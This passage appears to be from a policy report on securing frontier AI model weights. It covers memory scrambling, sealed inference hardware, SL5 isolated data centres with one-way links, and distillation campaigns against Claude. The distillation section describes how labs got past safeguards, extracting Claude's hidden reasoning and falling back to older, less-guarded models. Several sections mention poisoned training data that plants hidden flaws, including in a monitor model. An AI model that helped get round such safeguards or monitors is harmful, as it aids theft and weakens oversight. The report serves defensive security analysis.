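In tests on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, CloakLM's scattering reduced the share of memory still in unbroken order from over 90% to under 3%. The researchers then simulated a theft, assuming that the attacker knew the model's design and had one correct answer to test each attempt against. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model without CloakLM, but they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes with it.

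The extra traffic helped much less, raising the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. At that rate, a thief could still copy an accelerator's 125-gigabyte share of a one-terabyte model in a little over 20 minutes, so nearly all of the protection has to come from the scrambling.

The model ran at its normal speed between shuffles, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. For a one-terabyte model on eight accelerators that load in parallel, this would add more than two minutes to loading, which can otherwise take 20 seconds. The lab can also rearrange the pages regularly to confuse a thief who copies memory over a long period. Jain and colleagues consider the slowdown negligible if this happens once every 1,000 passes through the model, but that may be optimistic for a fast server. On the example server described earlier, 1,000 passes take about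 16 seconds and a shuffle takes about 1.5 seconds, so the server would lose almost a tenth of its output if it had to pause for the whole shuffle.

CloakLM works only if the attacker can't get the map. Jain and colleagues assume that the server's operating system and the software that divides the machine between customers are trustworthy, but in a rented data centre the host may control the latter. Confidential computing and scrambling therefore complement each other, because confidential computing keeps the host's software out of the protected area, and scrambling makes the weights harder to recover for an attacker who reads the memory some other way.

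Jain and colleagues say they aim to raise the thief's costs, not guarantee secrecy. They tested CloakLM against known attacks, which rely on memory being in order, but not against an attacker who had studied CloakLM and looked for a way around it, as a state agency would. CloakLM is cheap and works on existing chips, so a lab could reasonably use it as an obstacle, but eight hours of failed attempts are little evidence of what a hundred specialists could do in a year.

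### Hardware that keeps the weights inside

A more ambitious idea is to build a device that can't leak the weights even if attackers control all the software around it. Gekker and colleagues call this a secure weight module. The lab would load its weights into a sealed unit that would accept prompts, return answers, and do almost nothing else.

An ordinary accelerator can run any program, including one that copies its memory. The module would have only the instructions that inference requires. It would keep the weights in a separate write-once memory, hardwired only to the arithmetic circuits. A second, independent circuit would check for operations that shouldn't occur, and the casing would erase the secrets inside if it detected an attempt to open it. With no operating system and few functions, the module might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that parts of it work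 as intended, which they have little hope of doing for an ordinary accelerator with billions of transistors.

Nobody has built such a module yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing casings alone that can resist the strongest states, and expect the complete module to be several years from production. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. It is uncertain whether anyone can achieve that, because the module has to keep up with general accelerators, which get faster every year.

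The biggest commercial drawback is probably inflexibility. Labs often change the design of their models, and a chip limited to the operations today's models need may not be able to run next year's. The manufacturer also needs a way to fix bugs in the device's firmware, and attackers could exploit the update mechanism. A lab might accept these drawbacks for a few machines that serve its most dangerous model and keep the rest of its fleet on ordinary accelerators. Even a module that protected the weights perfectly would let customers collect the model's answers and use them to train an imitation.

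For now, confidential computing is much closer to everyday use than the secure weight module. Gekker and colleagues say that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring it to commercial inference on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's cloud. Their experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities and the secure weight module eighth.

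### Did Anthropic's hosting meet its own standard?

In November 2025, a critic publicly accused Anthropic of breaking its own security policy by keeping Claude's weights in ordinary cloud data centres. The policy promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", among other attackers, but not against "sophisticated insiders". The argument had three steps:

- Claude was available in many Amazon and Google regions, so its weights were probably in many of those companies' normal data centres.
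- A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team almost unlimited access to the machines and hide it from Anthropic.
- With that much access, a competent team could get the weights out. The critic cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference as a sign that data centres still lacked the necessary protections.

The critic complained that Anthropic had made a promise it couldn't keep, which would make its other promises less credible. The critic thought such a theft unlikely and didn't call the hosting reckless.

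Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied the same standard in the cloud as everywhere else and had made no exceptions, but couldn't discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee said instead that the scenario was outside the policy's scope because the policy excluded insiders. The dispute then depended on who counts as an insider.

The policy described sophisticated insiders as people who had, or could request, access to "systems that process model weights". Taken literally, this could include anyone at a cloud company who can reach the servers, a group the critic estimated at 2,000 to 3,000 people. The critic argued that most readers would think of 50 to 100 people at Anthropic. The employee said he had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of whom worked at Anthropic, and that he didn't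 know why the policy used the broader wording.

This narrower reading makes the policy more sensible but the promise harder to keep. The policy no longer excludes as an insider a cloud technician who can touch a server but has no permission to access the weights, so it has to protect against that person. The employee accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic did have such protection, though he didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners, and the critic remained unconvinced.

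Other commenters defended the cloud companies. One pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro system, which isolates customers' servers, so that no Amazon employee can get into them. An outside security firm, NCC Group, reviewed the design and found no gaps in these claims. This is good evidence that an executive couldn't simply log in and copy the weights, but weaker evidence that a team couldn't get them by taking a server apart. Another commenter noted that the same companies host secret government data. The critic answered that they do so in special facilities, while Claude also runs in ordinary ones.

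Some thought the scenario absurd, because a company that stole from its own customer would risk criminal charges and lose far more than it gained. The critic guessed a 50% chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of the theft, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The critic cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of a large company taking a similar risk. The low probability is a fair reason for Anthropic not to spend heavily on this threat, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, because its policy listed types of attacker without exempting those unlikely to try.

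The critic was probably wrong about one detail. The critic warned that Microsoft's data centres, which had just joined the list, were less secure than the others, but at that stage customers could buy Claude through Microsoft while it ran elsewhere. Microsoft Learn describes Claude running on infrastructure that Anthropic managed, and Tech Monitor says this option was formerly called Foundry Preview. Claude became generally available on Azure's own machines only in June 2026.

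The public evidence supports the critic on the technical question. Accelerators had no reliable defence against physical attack, and those from Google and Amazon also lacked built-in protected environments. Work to bring confidential computing to Claude on Amazon's cloud was still under way in 2026. Whether Anthropic broke its policy is less clear, because that depends on a definition its own employees interpret differently.

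Anthropic could settle much of this without helping a thief. It could say whether its promises cover cloud employees who have physical access but no permission to see the weights, and roughly how many there are. It could also say which models run only on hardware with a protected environment, and whether the host can reach the keys. Attestations would let an outside auditor check part of that information directly.

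The most useful evidence would come from giving an independent team a production server, the proper tools and the host's cooperation for several weeks to try to extract a dummy set of weights. Gekker and colleagues say that companies can already hire teams that imitate industrial spies and some state groups, though not the strongest states. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells such tests, but the claim is plausible, and an espionage team falls within that range. If the testers failed to extract the weights, Anthropic would have a good answer to the critic. If they succeeded, the company would have to improve the hardware, move the weights or narrow its promise.

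## Isolated data centres: what protection against states would require and what could still be served

A lab that doesn't want to depend on a host's locks and staff could move the weights of its best models into a data centre designed from the start to keep out state attackers. Two detailed designs appeared in 2026. One cuts the weights off from the public completely, while the other lets a limited group of users send questions and get answers.

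### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out version 0.1 of a standard for reaching SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. The group's technical side consists of about 100 engineers from AI labs, government and data centre companies, and senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. The standard extends NIST's catalogue of security controls, the main one in the United States, and NIST (2026) put the standard on the agenda of a July workshop.

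The draft addresses attackers in OC5, RAND's top class, who have budgets of up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding they need it.

The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone, the SL5 network, has an air gap, meaning no cable or radio link connects it to the internet or any other outside network. Nothing in it is open to the public. Researchers develop and test models there, and the network may join several sites, such as a remote data centre and an office in San Francisco. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

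The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the weights of the most sensitive models. Four rules set them apart:

- Each enclave is in a single building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly.
- Hardware limits how much data can leave.
- To move anything bigger than the limit allows, such as a whole model, staff have to carry encrypted drives.
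- Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run, so engineers can't try out a command to see what happens.

When models carry out research of their own, their experimental code runs on confined machines in the outer zone, away from the weights.

The rooms follow American rules for buildings that handle secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices, normally no windows, and entrances controlled by two interlocking doors. Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is processing, so the draft requires shielding around the rooms and a second layer around the racks that process the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

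Each staff member has one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the rooms unescorted, and two of them must always be present. Everyone who uses the SL5 network must do so from one of these rooms. Read literally, these rules would require a lab with 1,000 researchers to vet nearly all of them to a level meant for the few custodians of the weights, or have custodians escort them all day. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and they list this among the draft's open questions.

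No accelerator on sale fully meets the draft's requirements. The draft requires chips that protect themselves even when an attacker controls the rest of the server, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection. The chip would also have to check the order in which approved operations run, because an attacker could run several of them in an order that copies data out.

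The design is mainly intended for a lab that has almost automated its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the best models to come increasingly from research inside the company rather than from customers, so the design provides no public access. A government agency could perhaps join the network by building a shielded office and vetting its staff to the same standard, but nobody could use the model from home.

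### RAND's data centre with one-way links

The secure inference data centre that RAND proposed in August 2026 aims for the same level of protection, but it is designed to answer questions. It divides its systems into separate realms and connects them through data diodes, devices that physically let data flow in only one direction.

A typical data diode is a single optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software can make it send data back. Computers on the internet normally confirm to each other what they have received. Across a diode the sender gets no such confirmation, so it has to send spare copies or error-correcting data in case some of the message is lost.

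A service needs at least one diode for questions going in and another for answers coming out. Together they let data travel both ways, so a thief who controlled the inner machines could still hide pieces of the weights in the answers. The diodes help because they give each direction its own narrow path. The lab can cap and inspect outgoing traffic with simple devices that never handle incoming text, so an attacker can't take over those devices by sending a malicious question.

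RAND also wants formal verification of the protocols that carry data between realms, which means proving mathematically that they follow their specification in every possible case. Ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. To keep the proofs practical, RAND would give each part as few functions as possible and design it for this one purpose, down to the circuits. This makes the system harder to change, because changing a verified part usually means redoing some of the proof.

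RAND says that such a data centre can be built today with proven technology. RAND (2024) judged SL5 "currently not possible", and SecurityWeek reported from the same study that putting the necessary measures in place could take five years. The two judgements differ partly because the earlier study considered models that interact with the internet, while the new design gives up most of that interaction. RAND's new claim is convincing for diodes and shielded rooms, which governments have used for decades, but less so for the accelerators, given the gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so a working site is probably still some way off.

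### How much text one building could send out

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a limit on outgoing data, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the lab wants to delay a thief. If the lab wants the theft of a one-terabyte model to take at least a year, even if the thief can use every outgoing bit, the limit would be about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or roughly 550,000 answers of 1,000 tokens. The example server described earlier produces about that much text in a day, so the whole building could send out only one server's output. Compressing the answers to 18% of their size, as in the earlier experiments, would raise this to the output of five or six servers. If nine tenths of what the model writes is also reasoning that stays inside the building, about 55 servers could serve outside users. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 such servers, so more than 99% of its work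 would have to be for internal use.

These figures are inferences from one assumed limit. A larger model would allow a higher limit, and a thief who found a way to compress the weights would force a lower one. Recomputing a sample of answers could in theory justify a limit 200 times as high, if the results from small models hold for large ones. But under the draft standard, the hardware limit has to protect the weights even when every other protection has failed, and a lab that raised it because it trusted its other checks would lose that guarantee.

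The draft acknowledges that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a lab needs other controls if it isn't. Automated research meets this condition because weeks of experiments may end in a few pages of results, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces too much output to meet it.

### Which products would fit

No product sold to the general public could run on the SL5 network, because the draft standard bans public access. The products in this table are therefore judged against a looser design, which combines RAND's one-way links with the draft standard's rules on code, data and staff, with the limit of 2.7 gigabytes a day. The verdicts are inferences. The rules in the last column come from Thiergart and colleagues, except for fixed software, which RAND lists as a constraint of its design.

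| Product | Verdict | Rule that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Reduced: a limited number of known customers | Screening of all outside data, limit on outgoing data |
| Long reasoning | Survives for a limited number of customers | Reasoning can stay in the enclave |
| Coding agents with internet access | Excluded with open internet access, reduced without it | No outside connections |
| Voice | Reduced: speech produced elsewhere | Limit on outgoing data |
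| Video | Excluded | Limit on outgoing data |
| Customer fine-tuning | Reduced: a few customers, with slow checks | Strict screening of training data |
| Weekly model updates | Reduced for new weights, excluded for new software | Signed code, fixed software |
| Hosting in many countries | Reduced: a few trusted countries | Shielded buildings and vetted staff at every site |

**Text chat** would be difficult to serve because of its inputs as well as its outputs. The draft counts every prompt as outside data, which the lab has to hold in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening. The screening looks for text designed to manipulate the model, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing method does this reliably against a skilled attacker. False alarms would also be a problem at scale. If a service received 500 million messages a day and the screening flagged one in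 a thousand, it would hold back 500,000. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 1,000 people working eight hours a day. The draft would let the lab review only a sample, but customers whose flagged messages were not reviewed would still be waiting for an answer. At the same rates, a service that received 550,000 messages a day would need two reviewers to check every flagged message.

Answers would also arrive more slowly. RAND's 2024 list for SL5 includes "constant inference time", which stops an attacker from learning anything from how long the model takes. The simplest way to do this is to make every user wait the same time and deliver each answer in one piece. A ministry or a research institute could accept this, but people who use a chatbot for quick questions would probably switch to another service.

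**Long reasoning** suits an isolated data centre much better, because the model can work for an hour and send out only one page. The draft suggests removing the reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave. A few minutes of screening hardly matter to a user who expects to wait an hour. Constant timing is harder to maintain when one problem takes a minute and another takes a day, so the lab might have to sort requests into classes and release the answers at set times.

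Coding agents could still do a lot of useful work. A customer could upload a copy of a software project, and once it had been screened, the agent could edit and test it on a confined machine and return the changes. The lab could keep approved copies of common libraries and manuals inside the data centre. Customers would lose agents that can search the web, download whatever they need or repair a live website.

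A browser on an outside machine could restore some of this, with commands going out through one diode and web pages coming in through another. Commands are short enough to fit under the limit, but every page would count as outside data. If an agent read 200 pages and screening took 30 seconds each, it would wait 100 minutes and still face any hostile text that the screening missed. For research, the draft suggests that the strong model send out a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out. A lab could likewise let a weaker model browse the web, but this would make the agent worse, and agents are the product for which demand is newest.

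**Video** would quickly use up the whole building's daily allowance, which is enough for only about 440 ten-second clips at about 6 megabytes each. **Voice** could continue if the site sent out text and other machines turned it into speech, as described earlier, but every reply would have to wait for screening. That delay would be acceptable for dictated questions but too long for natural conversation.

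The customer's data makes **fine-tuning** difficult to offer. The draft allows fine-tuning inside an enclave but asks for stricter screening of training data than of most other inputs. A poisoned set of examples can give a model a hidden flaw that shows up only later, and automated screening is unreliable, so a careful lab would want people to read the files too. This might suit a few large customers who pay for it, but not thousands of companies that expect to upload a file and have an adapted model the same day. The lab would also have to guard the resulting add-ons in other ways, because they are small enough to be smuggled out without exceeding the limit on outgoing data.

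New model weights would be easier to deliver than changes to the inference software. The weights would arrive on encrypted drives, with two authorised people approving the transfer. A few drives can hold several terabytes, so weekly deliveries would be possible but laborious. Each software change would need testing and a signature, and perhaps new proofs, so the isolated site might wait months for a 10% speed-up already running on the ordinary fleet. Repairs would also be slow. RAND's 2024 description of SL5 puts security ahead of availability, and bars staff from connecting outside equipment to the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault. Customers would need a fallback during outages, presumably a weaker model hosted elsewhere.

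**Hosting in many countries** would be limited to a few sites. The draft permits several enclaves, but each needs its own shielded building and vetted staff, and it is still unclear how to screen people outside the United States. Customers whose data must stay in a country without a site could not use the service. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should decide which models and tasks may go to which countries, rather than accept or reject foreign sites altogether.

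Having fewer sites makes theft harder but physical attack more damaging. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. A service with 50 sites can keep running after losing three, but one with only two or three high-security sites might not survive a similar attack.

### What SL4 offers

SL4 is the obvious compromise, because it doesn't require complete isolation. RAND's 2024 study gives these differences:

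| | SL4 | What SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolated storage of weights, with reduced communication and a hardware limit on output | Complete isolation from the outside, except for serving |
| Hardware | Confidential computing where available, special hardware for outside connections | Formal verification of the key components |
| Software | Only approved programs | Only programs developed in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
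| Signals and timing | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on radio signals | Advanced protection, including constant inference time |
| People | Advanced programme against insiders, occasional integrity tests | Supervision for everyone who enters |

Judging by the SL4 rules, a lab at that level could probably keep selling most of its products over the internet, though high-volume outputs such as video would conflict with the limit on outgoing data. SL4 also lets a lab keep using outside software after checking it, which avoids a great deal of rewriting.

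RAND says that SL4 requires significantly more sacrifices in productivity and convenience than lower levels, and that labs may have to change how they set up data centres. Its experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought labs could use them without much harm to legitimate users, while others thought they would do severe harm and little good. The harm depends on whether a service sends out text or video, so both sides have a point. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

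SL4 isn't meant to stop the few operations that the strongest states care about most, which is a serious weakness if the best models become top targets. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) predicted that models able to automate AI research would be among the most valuable resources on earth. A state that agreed would probably make stealing them one of its top priorities.

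Even so, SL4 would reduce the number of countries that could steal a model. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a leading state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists and rival governments. If so, theft by one such state is bad, but less bad than leaving the model open to theft by dozens of groups.

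### Should labs start building now?

The best argument for starting now is that the slowest parts can't be hurried later. Chip companies have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a lab that asks for them after that has to wait for another generation of chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs can't add shielded buildings at short notice either. IAPS found that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states, and many will be in use for years.

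This protection may also be needed soon. The draft standard notes that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, the first of the Task Force's two target years. The Task Force's parent organisation thinks that if nothing changes, labs will probably automate their research before they reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* attributes this to the gap between current practice and the standard.

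Some early steps are cheap. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for heads of security, proposes laying extra network cables without using them yet, and recording, with employees' consent, which websites they use at work. With those records, the lab would know which work an air gap would disrupt before anyone has to work behind one.

Isolated sites could also help countries verify international agreements about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that a country can monitor how a rival uses a model only if it can see every running copy, which is far easier if the weights never leave a few known buildings.

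The most obvious objection is cost. The draft standard does not give a price for SL5, but the cost of delay can be estimated. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* calculates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value. If secure construction took an extra year, the delay alone would cost that much, before any spending on shielding or guards. The $500 million is about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so one such site looks affordable for a leading lab. At the same rate, delaying 10 gigawatts by a year would cost more than $50 billion, and the lab would also lose most of its sales because so little text could leave the buildings.

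Slower research may be the more serious drawback. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, researchers under such rules would wait for approvals, share ideas with fewer colleagues and have less access to the latest models. Safety research could suffer most, because much of it involves experiments on the strongest model available. Researchers who study a model's inner workings also need large amounts of data from inside it, which a limit on outgoing data restricts. Thiergart said in her talk that the strict separation of information in secret government programmes would reduce labs' productivity by a prohibitive amount, that American security clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert.

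The draft standard addresses some of these complaints by allowing city offices, replacing government clearances with private vetting, and leaving researchers fairly free to experiment in the outer zone. Staff could also keep using AI assistance by running the lab's own models behind the air gap. But anyone who needs to run new code directly on the weights would still have to get it tested and signed first, so an afternoon's work could take a week. The essay treats these burdens as minimal for a company whose technology might do extreme harm. That argument is convincing for a model that dangerous, but weak for one used mostly for routine tasks such as writing emails.

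Isolation can also create weaknesses. If a lab replaces popular outside software with its own tools, far fewer people will use those tools and report their flaws. According to the essay, AI will probably help find those flaws, but probably won't remove the disadvantage for at least a couple of years. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent sabotage, because training needs large amounts of data from outside. An attacker who can't steal a model might still poison the training data of a second model that monitors it.

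The last objection is that no lab will adopt a standard that stops it from selling anything. Thiergart herself asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at SL5. Under the draft, a lab would decide which models are dangerous enough to need SL5 and could keep selling the others from its ordinary fleet. This works if the best model earns more by doing research inside the company than it would from customers. That is still a forecast, and a lab that acts on it too early loses its customers to a competitor with a similar model and a lower security standard.

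For now, the evidence supports putting security requirements into chip contracts and building one or two isolated sites, rather than converting the fleet. A pilot site with a few hundred government or research users could also provide missing data on how many harmless prompts the screening holds back, how long an ordinary repair takes, and how much of the week researchers spend waiting for signatures.

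## Who is given access: copying through the API, restricted releases and models kept in-house

Even if a lab protects its weights perfectly, a competitor can train its own model on the answers the lab sells. Most business customers get these answers through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive replies. How much of the model's ability a competitor can copy this way depends on whom the lab gives access to and what it shows them.

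### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Someone distilling a model sends the teacher a large set of prompts and saves the answers. They then train the student to predict those answers token by token, as it learned to predict ordinary text. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation becomes a problem when a competitor does it without permission.

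A model's written reasoning is more useful to a distiller than its final answers. A student model that sees only that the answer to a hard maths problem is 42 learns little about solving the next one, while the written working would show it each step. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI labs, calls these reasoning traces a prime target.

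Egress caps and recomputation do little against distillation. The answers an attacker collects came from the model, so they match when the lab recomputes them. They also go to accounts that look like any other customer's, so they fit under a cap that leaves room for normal traffic.

### The campaigns of 2026

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

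The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the campaigns listed as May to July lasted all three months.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
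| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the text would take up about 950 gigabytes, almost as much as a one-terabyte model. The distillers received this text as customers, while a thief stealing the weights would have to get a similar amount of data past the lab's defences.

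Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so the labs mostly used proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and resell the access. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and kept answers for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect such transcripts.

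These counts measure traffic, not how much the student models learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba used some to build its own research tools. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but it gives no figures. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it identified them. The agencies name five of the same seven labs, which makes the overall account more credible, though some of their information may have come from Anthropic.

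According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, but Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently a failed attempt by Zhipu. Moonshot AI would also have had at most five weeks of access to Fable 5 before releasing Kimi K3's weights in July, because Fable 5 came out on June 9 and was unavailable for most of that month. The advisory's dates aren't always reliable either. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by the middle of 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

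### What a distilled copy lacks

A student model can imitate its teacher closely without having all of the teacher's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum says the result depends partly on how many outputs the distiller collects and how much computing power is available for training. The distiller also needs a good starting model and engineers who know how to train it. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough hardware to run them and gets the full model at once, including abilities nobody has thought to test for.

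Stolen weights would also be the best teacher model for distillation, because the thief could read the model's full reasoning and generate unlimited training data without an account that could be banned. But the thief would have only the version that was stolen, whereas a company distilling through the API can start again with each new release. It can also sell the distilled model openly under its own name, which would be risky with a stolen one.

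Like stolen weights, a distilled copy can be used without the lab's safeguards, which Anthropic says don't carry over in distillation. Anthropic also found that distillation can make the copy more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about them, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

### Is strict weight security worth the money?

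The campaigns suggest an argument for spending less on protecting weights. If each of Alibaba's exchanges had 9,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, then at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the bill would be:

- one exchange: 9,000 × $0.00001 + 1,000 × $0.00005 = $0.14
- 151 million exchanges: about $21 million

The actual cost was probably lower because Alibaba targeted older models and used fraudulent accounts. RAND's top class of attacker can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. An isolated data centre that could keep such an attacker out would lose a lab most of its sales. Meanwhile, the attacker's own companies could copy much of the model's ability through the API for a few million dollars. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a similar concern from White House science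 adviser Michael Kratsios, who warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

The reply is that a lab can control what it shows its customers, but a thief with the weights has the whole model. Zhipu, for example, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, found that Anthropic's safeguards spoiled what it collected, and eventually gave up. With the weights, it could have removed those safeguards. A lab can also close accounts and change what the API reveals once it notices a copying campaign, but it can't recall stolen weights.

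The argument for spending less on protecting weights is convincing for a model whose main value is commercial and which open models will match within months. It is much weaker for a model with abilities that the lab withholds from the public, because distillation gives only partial access to those abilities. It fails for a model that no outsider can use, because attackers have no answers to collect.

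### Keeping distillers out, and what honest users pay

Regional bans are the simplest countermeasure, but distillers can evade them by hiding their location. Most of the 5,380 accounts in one of the networks of Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A ban forces distillers to pay for proxies and false identities, but it also shuts out every honest developer in the banned country.

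Closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. When Anthropic later closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all the accounts together.

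Blocked distillers can also move to another provider, so the NSA, CISA and FBI want AI labs, cloud companies and resellers to share what they know. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one company's discovery could expose several campaigns. Honest customers would have to accept more companies exchanging information about their accounts.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the US government's promise to counter distillation would worry China's labs. He looks right so far, because Anthropic's three largest counts all come from the months after he wrote.

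#### Rate limits

A limit on each account's requests works only if distillers' accounts send far more than ordinary customers' accounts do. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent almost 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. That is about one every 100 seconds, which a busy software developer with a few agents could easily match. Moonshot AI's relay spread almost 300,000 requests over ten days and 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

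A limit of 100 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to run 30,000 accounts at its peak, but it would hardly have affected Moonshot AI. An honest customer's agent could use up the allowance in a single long task. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns instead, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. This is a better approach, though a company that has just bought a subscription for a big project would look much the same.

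#### Identity checks

Anthropic can ask for proof of identity when an account seems to resell access or operate from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers from having to prove who they are. Some honest customers will still have to provide identity documents because they were travelling or shared a network with someone whose account looked suspicious.

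Identity checks also miss distillers who use a real customer's stolen API key, because that customer would pass. The checks can even lead to the customer losing access because of what someone else did with the key. Anthropic does not report how many distillers its checks have stopped.

#### Hidden reasoning

Claude's customers see only summaries of its reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts the original, but distillers have repeatedly found ways around this. One lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude convert the encrypted reasoning back into text.

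Anthropic responded in Fable 5.1 by preventing new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before the model's reasoning in a multi-turn conversation. Distillers often made such changes to extract the reasoning, but honest developers also make them, for example to shorten a long conversation or give an agent a new tool halfway through. These developers can presumably start a new conversation instead, but would lose the reasoning so far.

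#### Weaker or altered answers

A lab can also recognise distillation by its prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes small models, called classifiers, that check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation. If one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5 and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers all the classifiers and includes harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many honest users Anthropic mistakes for distillers.

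Zhipu's retreat from Fable is the clearest effect Anthropic reports for any countermeasure, but it is a mixed success. Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's best model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. The classifiers that stopped Zhipu were also the ones against hacking, so they would not stop someone from copying Claude's ordinary coding skills. Opus 4.8 is also a strong model to copy from, and Alibaba used two older Opus models for its whole campaign. A lab could retire its older models sooner, but many customers have built products on them.

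The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. They also report that distillers already test answers for signs of such countermeasures. Altering answers looks like the worst option for honest users. Someone who is wrongly blocked can complain, but a customer who gets slightly worse answers without being told may never find out, and might put faulty code into a product.

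#### Longer data retention

Many distillation requests look harmless individually, so a lab has to compare many of them to see the pattern. But some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their data. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability. Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says the change affected only organisations with such agreements, since Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations.

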